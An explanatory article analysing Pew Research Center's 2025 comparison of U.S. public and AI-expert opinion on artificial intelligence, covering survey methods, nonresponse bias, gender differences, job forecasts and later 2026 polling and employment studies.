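# Pew Research Center's 2025 report "How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence"

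## How Pew surveyed the public and the experts

On 3 April 2025, Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, published *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, a report by McClain, Kennedy and colleagues. It compares two surveys from 2024, one of 5,410 U.S. adults and one of 1,013 experts whose work or research relates to artificial intelligence (AI). Its main result is that 56% of the experts, but only 17% of the public, expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years.

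The percentages that Pew prints side by side for the public and the experts are different kinds of number. Pew drew the public sample at random from the whole country and adjusted it to match the census. For the experts, it had to compile its own list, email everyone on it and use the answers that came back.

### The survey of the public

The 5,410 adults belong to the American Trends Panel, a standing group of people who have agreed to take Pew's surveys regularly. To recruit them, Pew picks households at random from the Postal Service's list of addresses, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and writes to each one. The adult with the next birthday takes part, so the household can't just send its most willing member. Nearly every adult in the country therefore has some chance of selection. Members who joined before 2018 were recruited through random telephone calls.

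Between 12 and 18 August 2024, Pew invited 5,961 panel members to take this survey, and 5,410 did, a response rate of 91%. Interviewers surveyed 215 of them by telephone, and the rest answered online.

That 91% is the response rate among people who were already on the panel. Of the people Pew first approached, 11% answered the recruitment survey. Pew then invited some of them to join the panel, 73% of those agreed, and 40% of the people who joined were still active when this survey began. Multiplying the four rates (0.11 × 0.73 × 0.40 × 0.91) gives a cumulative response rate of about 3%.

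Such a low response rate could cause nonresponse bias, the error that arises when people who answer hold different views from people who don't. To reduce this risk, Pew weights the answers, counting some more than others. If a group makes up 20% of the respondents but 10% of adults, each answer from that group counts half. Pew first gives each panel member a weight based on their chance of being recruited, then adjusts the weights until the sample matches known figures for the population's age, gender, education, race, region, party, religion, frequency of internet use and volunteer work. The adjustment also corrects for Pew's decision to invite extra Hispanic men, Black men and Asian adults, whose groups would otherwise be too small to study.

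Weighting cannot correct every bias in who joins the panel. For example, if people who dislike AI were more likely to join than others of the same age, education and party, no census table would show it. But people join the panel to answer surveys on many subjects, so there is little reason to think that views on AI in particular decided who signed up.

Pew gives the public results a margin of sampling error of 1.6 percentage points, which means that chance in the random draw is likely to move a result by no more than that, at the usual 95% level of confidence. A simple random sample of 5,410 people would have a margin of about 1.3 points. Pew's margin is larger mostly because weighting the responses reduces precision. The margin does not cover nonresponse bias, but 17% is still a reasonable estimate of what American adults thought in August 2024.

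### Building a list of experts

Nobody keeps a register of AI experts in the United States, so Pew compiled its own list from conference programmes. With advice from three outside specialists, its researchers chose 21 AI-related conferences held in 2023 or 2024 and listed everyone who had presented at them or had a paper in their proceedings.

Pew's choice of conferences in effect determined who counted as an expert, and it chose a wide range. The list includes NeurIPS and AAAI, two of the main academic meetings for technical AI research, as well as FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, and AIES, on AI and ethics. It also includes trade events such as Ai4, the AI Summit New York and World Summit AI, and smaller meetings on AI in government, finance and healthcare. Pew counted NeurIPS and the affinity groups that meet alongside it, such as Black in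 AI and Women in ML, as one conference. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the study, Brian Kennedy, one of the report's authors, explained that Pew included the affinity groups to help reach women and Black and Hispanic researchers, who make up a small share of the computing field.

A list of this sort leaves out engineers who build AI products but don't publish or give talks. It probably also overrepresents university researchers, since an academic paper often has half a dozen authors, while a trade talk usually has one or two speakers.

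Pew removed people who lived abroad to keep the experts comparable with the American public, which left 8,377 names. It found email addresses for 7,933 of them and invited them all. Pew began the survey by asking whether respondents' work or research related to AI and whether they lived in the United States, and these questions screened out only 29 people.

Getting the experts to respond was harder. Pew sent a first batch of 600 invitations on 14 and 15 August 2024 and received very few completed surveys. It paused until the academic year began and rewrote the invitation to make it more appealing and emphasize the topic. In September it tested a $25 gift card on 400 people, offering it to a random half. Based on the result, Pew offered the card to everyone in the full launch on 3 October and followed up with three reminders. By 31 October it had 1,013 completed surveys, most of which must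 have come in during October.

The response rate was 12%, by a strict calculation that counts as nonrespondents the 444 people whose addresses Pew never found. Of the other nonrespondents, 6,850 never opened the survey and so never saw its questions. Only 41 refused or gave up partway, so the questions themselves kept very few people from responding.

Pew also interviewed 30 of the experts by video, for about half an hour each, in October and November 2024. It wanted to let people explain their views in their own words, and to hear from groups too small to analyse in the survey. Pew therefore picked roughly equal numbers of men and women, and of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian experts. The report uses quotations from these interviews throughout to illustrate opinions, but they don't show how common those opinions are.

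### Who answered

Of the experts surveyed, 74% were men and 21% were women. Half were Asian, 32% White, 5% Hispanic and 2% Black. Two in five were under 30, and the same share were students. 66% had a paid job at a college or university, 21% at a private company and 2% in government. Two-thirds had worked on or studied AI for less than ten years.

The term "AI experts" therefore slightly overstates the group's seniority. Many of them were presumably doctoral students with a paper at a large conference. They still qualify as experts, since doctoral students do a great deal of AI research, but the group was not mainly senior scientists or heads of AI companies.

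Pew could not weight the expert answers because weighting needs a benchmark, and there is no census of AI experts to supply one. Nobody knows, for example, whether women should have made up 30% of the sample or 15%. The proportion matters because male experts were much more optimistic than female experts, so a different mix would have changed the overall results. Asked whether the results represent the views of all AI experts, Kennedy answered "No" and said they represent the experts who responded.

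### How far the 56% can be trusted

Pew reports a margin of sampling error of 3.1 points for the experts, but it is of little use. The standard formula gives that figure for a random sample of 1,013 people, whereas Pew invited everyone on its list who had an address. Chance in the selection of names therefore had almost no effect on the result, but differences between the 12% who answered and the 88% who did not could distort it.

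Some arithmetic gives an idea of how large the distortion could be. Excluding the 29 people who failed the screening, the list has 8,348 names. Of the 1,013 who answered, 56%, or about 567, expected AI to have a positive impact on the country. If experts were really no more optimistic than the public, 17% of the whole list, or about 1,419 people, would expect a positive impact. Since 567 of them answered, the other 852 would make up about 12% of the 7,335 people who did not.

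That would mean that 40% of the optimists on the list answered the survey, compared with 6% of everyone else. Enthusiasts may well be more willing to spend time on a survey about AI, especially after an invitation that emphasized the topic, but a sixfold difference is very hard to believe.

Smaller differences are easy to credit, and they do real damage to the 56%:

| If this share of nonrespondents were optimists | the share on the whole list would be |
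|---|---|
| 12% | 17% |
| 30% | 33% |
| 40% | 42% |
| 50% | 51% |
| 56% | 56% |

The row with 42% would be correct if 16% of the optimists and 9% of the other experts answered, which could happen in any email survey. Optimists would then be a minority of the experts, and it would be false that most AI experts expect AI to be good for the country. Optimists would still be far more common among experts than among the public. The direction of the gap is therefore much more certain than its size, and a difference of a few points between experts and the public on any other question should count for very little.

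### Expert in what?

The survey would be open to another objection even if everyone on the list had replied. Writing papers on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, does not make someone an expert on elections, schools or the labour market. A labour economist may be a better authority on how AI will affect employment.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) criticise a 2023 survey that asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. They argue that such surveys treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hide researchers' uncertainty and disagreement. They also advise scepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology in which they have a financial or political stake. Some evidence suggests that expertise is narrow even within AI. *Why do Experts Disagree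 on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts about the danger from very advanced systems, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, the field that studies such risks.

Pew's survey is less exposed to this than the 2023 one. Pew asked for answers such as "somewhat positive" or "not sure" rather than probabilities of extinction, and its conference list includes people who study AI's social effects professionally. However, Pew did ask for predictions 20 years ahead, and its tables divide the experts by gender, age and workplace but not by field, so readers can't tell whether the ethicists at FAccT agreed with the engineers at NeurIPS.

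The objection is a reason not to give the 56% much weight as a forecast, but the figure is still a valuable record of what people in the field believed about their own work. Their beliefs matter even if they turn out to be wrong, because these people build AI systems and advise others about them. They have real knowledge of what AI can do, but their careers also depend on it, and the survey can't separate the effects of these two influences on their answers.

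### Other surveys of AI researchers

Three recent surveys help test whether the gap Pew found between the public and experts was due to who happened to reply. If it was, surveys that drew on different lists of people should sometimes show no such gap.

O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, surveyed researchers in June and July 2024, just before Pew. They collected names from papers on arXiv, a website where scientists post their work before formal publication, and emailed 99,516 randomly selected authors worldwide. The response rate was 7.6%, lower than Pew's, and they analysed 4,260 replies. A quarter of the respondents who named a country worked in the United States. Of the researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or equalled its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics, the corresponding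 figures were 57% and 28%.

Most of the gap between the 87% and Pew's 56% comes from how the answers were counted. Adding the people who expected equal amounts of good and harm raises Pew's figures to 79% for experts and 50% for the public. The two pairs of figures are then close, even though the questions and countries differ.

O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a 2025 study in which Bao, Calice and Brossard used the answers of 2,352 AI scientists to sort people into types by their views of AI. About 21% of the scientists were plainly positive about AI, compared with 4% of the public. The largest group of scientists, 41%, saw both high benefits and high risks. Pew's question used a single scale from very positive to very negative, so it did not measure how many of the people who gave positive answers were also worried.

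Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, found much gloomier views. In 2025 they surveyed 76 AI practitioners from universities and industry and 212 members of the public, most of them in Europe. The practitioners were again more hopeful than the public, but only 33% had a favourable view of AI's long-term effect on society, while 51% had an unfavourable one. Among the public, 10% were favourable and 77% unfavourable.

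That is a problem for anyone who quotes 56% as the opinion of the field, though 76 people is a small sample. Loakman and Lin found their respondents through university email lists, social media, industry contacts and a website where people fill in each other's surveys. They criticize Pew for relying on a panel, which they think introduces substantial response bias. Their criticism is weak because Pew recruits its panel at random from postal addresses, which makes it a better guide to the public than their own volunteers from Reddit. Their practitioners may have been gloomier because they were European, because they answered a year later, or because of how the invitation reached them, but we can't tell which from the data.

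All three comparisons match Pew's finding that people who work on AI think better of it than other people do. They differ on how many people in the field are hopeful, as one would expect from the arithmetic on nonresponse.

Pew seems not to have repeated its expert survey, so its latest figures for experts date from October 2024. Its 2026 reports on AI cover only the public. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 U.S. adults in February for a general report on Americans and AI. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) draws on a June survey of 3,488 adults. *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026), an August analysis of opinion on jobs, still links to the 2025 report for Pew's earlier work on the subject.

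## Whether AI will be good for the country, and how male and female experts differ

Pew asked the experts and the public the same question: would the impact of AI "on the U.S. over the next 20 years" be positive, negative or an equal mix of the two? McClain and colleagues report these answers from 2024:

| Expected impact on the U.S. | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 25% | 4% |
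| Somewhat positive | 31% | 12% |
| Equally positive and negative | 23% | 33% |
| Somewhat negative | 11% | 19% |
| Very negative | 4% | 15% |
| Not sure | 6% | 16% |

In total, 56% of the experts and 17% of the public gave one of the two positive answers, while 15% of the experts and 35% of the public gave one of the two negative ones. (Pew adds before it rounds, so the public's totals are a point higher than the sum of the rows.) The experts were almost four times as likely to give a positive answer as a negative one, while the public was twice as likely to give a negative answer as a positive one.

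More of the public was unsure, but that does not account for the gap. Even if every unsure member of the public had answered positively, the positive share would have reached only 33%.

Pew let respondents decide what counts as a positive impact. One person might judge by economic growth and another by how many people share in it, so two people who expect the same future could give different answers. Respondents may also have had different technologies in mind. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a February survey of the public, 29% of adults named chatbots as the first type of AI they thought of, while 8% named robots or something from science fiction.

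### Excitement, personal benefit and major harm

The experts were also more hopeful on most related questions. Pew found that 47% of experts and 11% of the public were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life. In both groups, 38% were equally excited and concerned.

Among the experts, 76% thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally, compared with 24% of the public. A third of the public was unsure. Both groups were more hopeful about their own lives than about the country. By subtraction, at least 20% of the experts expected to gain from AI personally but did not expect a positive impact on the United States.

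The public was most hopeful about medical care, which 44% expected AI to improve and 19% expected it to harm. Among experts, 84% expected an improvement. Experts were also more optimistic about schools, which 61% of them expected AI to improve, compared with 24% of the public, and about the arts (48% of experts and 20% of the public). But about 43% of experts expected AI to harm personal relationships, twice as many as expected it to help, and only 22% thought it extremely or very likely that AI would make people happier.

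Pew also asked how likely AI was to "cause major harm to humans" in the next 20 years. Among experts, 20% thought this extremely or very likely, compared with 35% of the public. Another 30% of experts chose "somewhat likely", bringing their total to about half. Some of this half must also have expected a positive impact overall, because the two groups add up to more than 100% of experts.

Pew did not define "major harm". A respondent could have been thinking of fatal self-driving car accidents, fraud on a huge scale, or a war. The 20% is therefore not an estimate of the risk of human extinction and can't be compared with surveys that ask researchers for one.

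### The public since 2024

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in February 2026, 16% of U.S. adults expected AI to have a positive impact on the country and 40% expected a negative one. Another 31% expected an equal mix, and 13% were unsure. The positive share had barely changed since 2024, but the negative share had risen five points, more than sampling error would be likely to produce.

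However, Pew asked about the impact on "the U.S." in 2024 and on "society" in 2026. The questionnaire from Pew Research Center (2026) has "society" in both the web and telephone versions, so the change is not just loose phrasing in the published report. Someone who expects AI to make the United States richer and stronger but its people lonelier might well answer the two questions differently.

The question about excitement and concern is a better guide to the trend because Pew kept its wording the same. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited in June 2026, compared with 51% in August 2024. So the rise from 35% to 40% on the reworded question may be partly due to the change in wording.

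Opinion did change among adults under 30. The share expecting a negative impact rose from 31% in 2024 to 48% in February 2026, and the share expecting a positive one fell from 21% to 14%. On the unchanged question, the share of under-30s more concerned than excited rose by almost as much, from 39% to 55%. The share among all adults stayed flat because concern fell from 56% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64.

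Two in five of Pew's experts were under 30. In 2024, 57% of these younger experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, but nobody knows whether they have since become warier too.

### Male and female experts

Men were more optimistic than women in both groups:

| | Male experts | Female experts | Men in the public | Women in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expect a positive impact on the U.S. | 63% | 36% | 22% | 12% |
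| More excited than concerned | 53% | 30% | 15% | 7% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 81% | 64% | 31% | 18% |
| Would one day trust AI with important decisions | 58% | 30% | 18% | 9% |
| Think AI's designers take women's views into account well | 50% | 27% | 33% | 22% |

McClain and colleagues stress that the gender gaps are wider among the experts. This is mostly true in percentage points, but partly because only 17% of the public expects AI to have a positive impact on the country, which leaves much less room for a wide gap. For the public's gap to match the experts' 27 points, about 31% of men and only 4% of women would have to be positive. In both groups, men were about 1.8 times as likely as women to expect a positive impact. On medical care, where more of the public is positive, its gap (54% of men, 34% of women) is about as large as the experts' (89% and 72%). Gender may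 therefore matter about as much among the public as among the experts.

The sample included about 213 women and 750 men. Even if Pew had drawn them at random, the 27-point gap would have a margin of error of about 7 points.

The low response rate casts less doubt on this gap than on the 56% figure. If optimists of both sexes were twice as likely as other experts to answer the survey, the true shares would be 46% of men and 22% of women, still a 24-point gap. Nonresponse could have produced the whole gap only if optimism made men much more likely to reply but had little effect on whether women replied.

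### Why female experts might be warier

Age can't explain the 27-point gap between male and female experts, because experts of all ages gave nearly the same answers. Where they work can't explain much of it either. Among experts at private companies, 63% expected a positive impact, compared with 55% at colleges and universities. Even if every man in the sample had worked for a company and every woman for a university, that would account for only 8 of the 27 points.

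Research field is a more promising explanation, though Pew's tables don't include it. Women may have been more likely to come from the conferences on fairness and ethics, where people study AI's harms. If, hypothetically, 65% of engineers and 30% of ethics researchers expected a positive impact, about 83% of the women and 6% of the men would have to work on ethics for field to explain the whole gap. That division is implausibly sharp, so field probably explains only part of the gap.

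Female experts were far more worried than male experts about bias, the misuse of personal data and inaccurate information, but about equally worried about job loss. They were also more critical of the people who design AI. Among female experts, 64% thought designers did not take women's views into account well, compared with 31% of male experts. Women were also more likely to think designers neglected the views of other groups. For example, 69% of them thought this about Black adults' views, compared with 48% of the men.

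Beatrice Magistro, R. Michael Alvarez and colleagues examined whether attitudes to risk help explain why women are more sceptical of AI than men. Their study, published in *PNAS Nexus* in January 2026, used a survey of about 3,000 people in the United States and Canada. According to Caltech's *New study examines gender differences in perceptions of artificial intelligence risk*, women's greater scepticism came partly from a general reluctance to take risks and partly from greater exposure to the risks of AI.

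They tested this with an experiment that varied the probability that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. As the probability fell, women's support for companies adopting AI dropped more steeply than men's. Northeastern University (2026), where Magistro works, reports that women were more sceptical than men only when the economic outcome was uncertain. Exposure at work can't fully explain the gap, though, since women saw AI as riskier than men did whether it was likely to complement their jobs or replace them (Fortune, 2026).

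This explanation fits the public better than it fits Pew's experts. The experiment was about employment, and job loss is one of the few subjects on which male and female experts had similar worries. Female experts could still be more cautious about risk in general, but Pew didn't ask about that.

Women may also be warier of AI because they know less about it, though this can hardly apply to women who do AI research for a living. *Gender differences in artificial intelligence*, a study of anxiety about AI, found that women reported more anxiety, less knowledge of AI and less use of it than men.

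Lack of familiarity doesn't explain much of the gap between men's and women's opinions of AI in the wider population either. In 2024, 39% of men and 28% of women had used a chatbot. By February 2026 the figures were 50% and 47%, according to Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026), although men still used chatbots more often. The gap in opinion didn't narrow, though it should have if unfamiliarity had been holding women's opinions down. Among men, 22% expected AI to have a positive impact on society, compared with 11% of women.

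Worry about AI may affect how much people use it, rather than the other way around. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) used British surveys of about 9,200 people from 2023 and 2024. It found that the gender gap in the use of generative AI was especially large among people who worried about its effects on mental health and the environment, and that worries about society predicted women's use better than men's. Among Pew's experts, 43% of men but only 18% of women expected AI to do good for the environment.

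In *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, a study of 1,151 people, men scored slightly higher than women on fear of losing their jobs to AI, although women scored higher on fear of an AI revolt.

### Does the make-up of the sample explain the gap with the public?

Men made up about three-quarters of the expert sample. With equal numbers of men and women, the expert figure would have been about 50%, halfway between the men's 63% and the women's 36%, and the gap with the public would have been about 33 points instead of 39. Female experts were still about twice as likely as the public to be optimistic.

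Half of the experts were Asian, and Asian Americans are the most hopeful group that Pew reports within the public. Of the English-speaking Asian adults in the 2024 survey, 31% expected AI to have a positive impact, compared with 19% of Hispanic adults and 15% of both White and Black adults. The share of Asian adults was still 25 points below the share of experts.

The same calculation can be run in the other direction, by giving the public the experts' characteristics:

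| If the public had the experts' mix of | its positive share would be about |
|---|---|
| men and women | 20% |
| racial and ethnic groups | 24% |
| ages | 18% |

Adding the three increases together gives about 28%, half of the expert figure. This is a rough estimate because the characteristics overlap, and their combined effect could be larger or smaller than the sum.

The biggest omission is education, because 86% of the experts had postgraduate education and Pew's tables do not break down the public's answers to this question by schooling. Income is a partial substitute. In 2026, 23% of upper-income adults expected a positive impact on society, seven points above the average. Adding all seven points would raise the estimate to 35%, which still leaves more than 20 points unexplained.

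### Knowledge, self-interest and different risks

One explanation is that experts are more hopeful because they understand AI better. Experts who had used chatbots were also more likely than users in the public to find them extremely or very helpful (61% compared with 33%). Gottfried and colleagues found a weak link between awareness and optimism within the public: 20% of adults who had heard a lot about AI expected a positive impact, compared with 13% of those who had heard a little. But almost the same share of each group expected a negative impact (39% and 41%).

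The trend over time also suggests that familiarity with AI doesn't make people more optimistic about it. Between August 2024 and February 2026, the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose from 40% to 48%, and the share using chatbots rose from 33% to 49%, yet the public grew no more hopeful. Adults under 30 had heard the most about AI and used chatbots the most, but were the most negative age group. However, using a chatbot teaches people very little about how it works or what the next one will be able to do, so technical knowledge could still make people more optimistic. Pew has not measured that knowledge among the public.

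Self-interest is just as plausible an explanation. Experts' careers depend on AI, and three-quarters of them expected to benefit from it. Experts at companies were only 8 points more positive than those at universities, not much more than chance could produce in groups of that size. The gap might be much larger if self-interest were the main cause, but this is a weak test because university researchers also depend on interest in AI for their grants and students, and many of those students will want jobs at the same companies. A better argument against pure self-interest is that experts were not positive about AI on every question. For instance, they were as gloomy as the public about its effect on elections.

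Upper-income adults were more likely than lower-income adults to expect AI to have a positive effect on society (23% against 14%) and on themselves (34% against 17%). They had also heard more about AI, so the public's answers don't help to separate the effect of knowledge from that of self-interest.

Experts and the public may also disagree because they face different risks. A machine-learning researcher and a cashier could make the same forecast about AI but have very different reasons to welcome it. The change among young adults fits this explanation fairly well, since they have most of their working lives ahead of them and became more worried about jobs over the same two years.

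The gender gap is the best evidence that knowledge and career interest don't fully explain experts' views of AI. Male and female experts presumably know similar things about the technology and have similar careers at stake, yet their answers on whether AI will be good for the country were 27 points apart. The evidence would be stronger if Pew had published the comparison between men and women within each field.

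A survey of people outside AI who are as educated and well paid as the experts, such as chemists or lawyers, would do more to settle the matter. If about half of them expected AI to be good for the country, education and financial security would explain most of the gap between experts and the public. If only a fifth did, the cause would have to be something about working on AI. To separate knowledge from self-interest, researchers would then have to follow students from before they entered the field, to see whether they became more hopeful as they learned or chose AI because they were already hopeful.

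## What each group expects for jobs

Work and the economy divided the experts and the public more than any other subject in 2024. Pew asked about them in several ways, and the answers are easy to run together. People who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs may still think it will improve the jobs that remain, or make the country richer. McClain and colleagues report these results:

| | AI experts | Public |
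|---|---|---|
| AI will lead to fewer jobs in the U.S. over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to more jobs | 19% | 5% |
| AI will not make much difference to the number of jobs | 33% | 14% |
| Not sure about the number of jobs | 10% | 16% |
| AI will have a positive impact on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will have a positive impact on the economy | 69% | 21% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to make humans more productive | 74% | 17% |
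| Extremely or very concerned about AI leading to job loss | 25% | 56% |

Twice as many experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs as expected it to increase the number. Experts as a group differed from the public mainly because a third of them thought AI would make little difference. Altogether, 52% of experts expected more jobs or little change, compared with 19% of the public.

The 64% who answered "fewer jobs" don't necessarily expect mass unemployment, because Pew didn't ask how many jobs would be lost. Someone who expects AI to destroy 1% of jobs and someone who expects it to destroy half of them would both give that answer. Pew also didn't specify whether "fewer" meant fewer than today or fewer than there would be without AI. Employment could grow with the population for 20 years and still end up lower than it would have been without AI.

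The experts' hopes for work and productivity are consistent with job losses. If AI takes over the dull parts of accounting, accountants who keep their jobs may enjoy them more, even if firms employ fewer accountants. Higher productivity can itself cause job losses, because a firm needs fewer staff when each produces more, unless its sales also grow. At least 13% of the experts must have expected both higher productivity and fewer jobs, because the shares expecting each add up to 113%.

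Some employers expect the same combination. Genre and Parpais report on a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 French firms in early 2026. The firms expected AI to bring larger productivity gains and have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

Most of the public expected AI to reduce jobs, and 45% thought it was unlikely to make humans more productive. These answers can be consistent because Pew asked about "humans", which includes people who lose their jobs. Replacing staff with software usually raises output per remaining worker, but it doesn't make the people it replaces more productive.

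Of the seven possible harms that Pew listed, job loss worried the experts least. At least 14% of them expected fewer jobs but were not highly concerned about job loss. It ranked sixth among the public, whose biggest worry was people using AI to impersonate others.

### Ten occupations

Pew also asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs in ten occupations. It asked half of each sample about each occupation, or about 2,700 adults and 500 experts. The table starts with the occupations where experts were more pessimistic than the public and ends with those where they were more optimistic.

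| Occupation | Experts: fewer jobs | Public: fewer jobs | Experts: more jobs | Public: more jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck drivers | 62% | 33% | 6% | 5% |
| Lawyers | 38% | 23% | 13% | 10% |
| Software engineers | 50% | 48% | 27% | 24% |
| Journalists | 60% | 59% | 6% | 5% |
| Cashiers | 73% | 73% | 3% | 2% |
| Mental health therapists | 27% | 29% | 27% | 12% |
| Factory workers | 60% | 67% | 9% | 4% |
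| Musicians | 35% | 45% | 9% | 5% |
| Medical doctors | 18% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Teachers | 31% | 43% | 12% | 5% |

With groups of this size, chance alone could produce a difference of about 5 points between experts and the public, even if Pew had drawn the experts at random. The low response rate among experts adds doubt. The two groups therefore gave effectively the same forecasts of job losses for software engineers, journalists, cashiers and therapists, and the 7-point difference on factory workers is only weak evidence that they disagree. The differences on truck drivers and lawyers are stronger evidence.

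Averaged over the ten occupations, about 45% of each group expected fewer jobs. For the total number of jobs, the share expecting fewer was 25 points higher among the public than among experts. The public's uncertainty about individual occupations explains some of the difference between these two results. Excluding people who were unsure or did not answer, an average of 48% of experts and 55% of the public expected fewer jobs in the ten occupations. The gap was still much wider for total jobs, where 43% of experts and 77% of the public expected fewer.

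The ten occupations leave out nurses, builders and office clerks, among others, so they do not represent American work as a whole. The results still suggest that experts and the public disagree more about whether other jobs will replace those lost to AI than about which jobs will be lost.

Another possible explanation is that a broad question about jobs partly measures how people feel about AI in general, whereas a question about cashiers makes them think about that specific job. Pew's data can't rule this out.

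### Why fewer cashiers need not mean fewer jobs

An expert can expect fewer cashier jobs and no fall in total employment without contradiction. Suppose a town has 100 jobs, ten of them for cashiers, and AI eliminates five of those ten. Total employment stays the same if the number of other jobs grows by about 6%, from 90 to 95. That might happen because shops with lower costs charge less, leaving customers more money to spend on restaurants, repairs or childcare.

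DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a paper from the French Treasury, describes how AI can replace workers whose tasks it automates but can also increase demand for labour by making workers more productive. The French Treasury thinks research cannot yet determine the overall effect because too little time has passed and firms still use AI only modestly.

Both effects can occur within a single occupation. Suppose AI lets each software engineer produce twice as much, and software becomes cheaper. If customers then buy three times as much software, firms will need 50% more engineers. If customers buy only 50% more software, firms will need 25% fewer engineers. Forecasting the number of engineers therefore requires predicting both what AI can do and how much more software people will want. This may be why about a quarter of each group expected more jobs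 for software engineers while about half expected fewer.

Growth in other jobs might not make up for the losses. One expert Pew interviewed thought AI was creating perhaps 10 jobs for every 1,000 it eliminated. New jobs may also go to different people, so a cashier who loses a job might not get one of them even if the total number of jobs stays the same. How much new work appears depends on consumers and employers, so knowing what AI can do doesn't help much in predicting it.

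### Truck drivers and doctors

Pew also asked whether AI "today", meaning in 2024, would do better or worse than people whose job it was to do certain tasks. The answers help to explain why experts and the public disagreed so much about truck drivers. Four of the tasks correspond to occupations on Pew's list:

| Task and occupation | Experts: AI does it better | Public: AI does it better | Experts: fewer jobs | Public: fewer jobs |
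|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving someone somewhere; truck drivers | 51% | 19% | 62% | 33% |
| Making a medical diagnosis; doctors | 41% | 26% | 18% | 28% |
| Writing a news story; journalists | 33% | 19% | 60% | 59% |
| Writing a song; musicians | 16% | 14% | 35% | 45% |

Half of the experts thought AI was already the better driver, while the public was twice as likely to think it was worse as to think it was better. Driverless taxis were running in only a few American cities, so most people had probably never used one. For truck drivers, 62% of experts expected fewer jobs, compared with 33% of the public. Uncertainty doesn't explain this gap, because the public's share would have reached only 54% even if the 21% who were unsure had all expected fewer jobs.

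Trust in AI driving is a plausible explanation for expecting fewer truck drivers, because driving takes up most of a truck driver's day. But Pew asked about trusting AI to carry passengers, not freight, and it hasn't published how many of the people who trusted AI to drive also expected fewer truck drivers.

Experts were more likely than the public to think AI would be better than doctors at diagnosis, but less likely to expect it to lead to fewer jobs for doctors. Diagnosis is only part of a doctor's job, so experts may have expected doctors to use AI for it and spend the time they saved on treatment or on seeing more patients.

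Many experts also expected AI to take jobs that it did badly in 2024. For example, 47% thought it was worse than people at writing news stories, but 60% expected fewer journalists. They might have expected AI to improve over 20 years, or employers to accept worse writing because it costs less. The two groups also differed on customer service, where 42% of experts and 19% of the public thought AI would do better than people.

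### Employment by 2026

Employment figures from 2026 give an early indication of how AI might affect jobs, but they can't show which group was right because the forecasts run to 2044.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, an American payroll company, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms. It ranks occupations by how exposed their tasks are to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, compared with about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

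Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Firms were mostly hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and employment fell mainly in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to help them work.

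Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they have not proved that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for the education that occupations require, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. Some differences between exposed and less exposed occupations also predate ChatGPT. Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the paper, dispute that AI explains the fall in young workers' employment. But the gap persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or account for remote work, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain. AI is probably part of the cause, but nobody knows how much of the gap it explains.

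*Generative AI*, an October 2026 French study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues published by the Banque de France, similarly found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations more exposed to AI since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. But fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that reported intensive use of AI and other firms.

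So far, the change is clearer in who gets hired than in how many people have jobs. Pew's question about the number of jobs could not measure a change in who gets hired. Both studies focus on generative AI, which mainly affects work with text, code and images, so they are little help in predicting whether AI will replace truck drivers or factory workers.

### Fears about jobs in 2026

The public has become more pessimistic about jobs since the 2024 survey. In June, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) repeated the question about the number of jobs word for word. The share expecting fewer jobs rose from 64% to 71%, well beyond the margin of sampling error. The share expecting little difference fell from 14% to 10%, and the share expecting more jobs stayed at 5%.

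Overall concern about AI barely changed over the same period, so the rise can't simply reflect a darker mood about the technology. People aged 50 to 64 had become less concerned about AI in general, but McClain and Park found that they were no less likely to expect job losses:

| Age | Expected fewer jobs in 2024 | Expected fewer jobs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% |
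| 50–64 | 69% | 72% |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% |

The rise was steepest among adults under 30, an age group that includes some of the workers in the American and French hiring studies. Young adults may have noticed that first jobs were harder to find, or read about it in the news. Pew did not ask why people expected fewer jobs, so its figures can't show how much of the rise came from experience and how much from news coverage.

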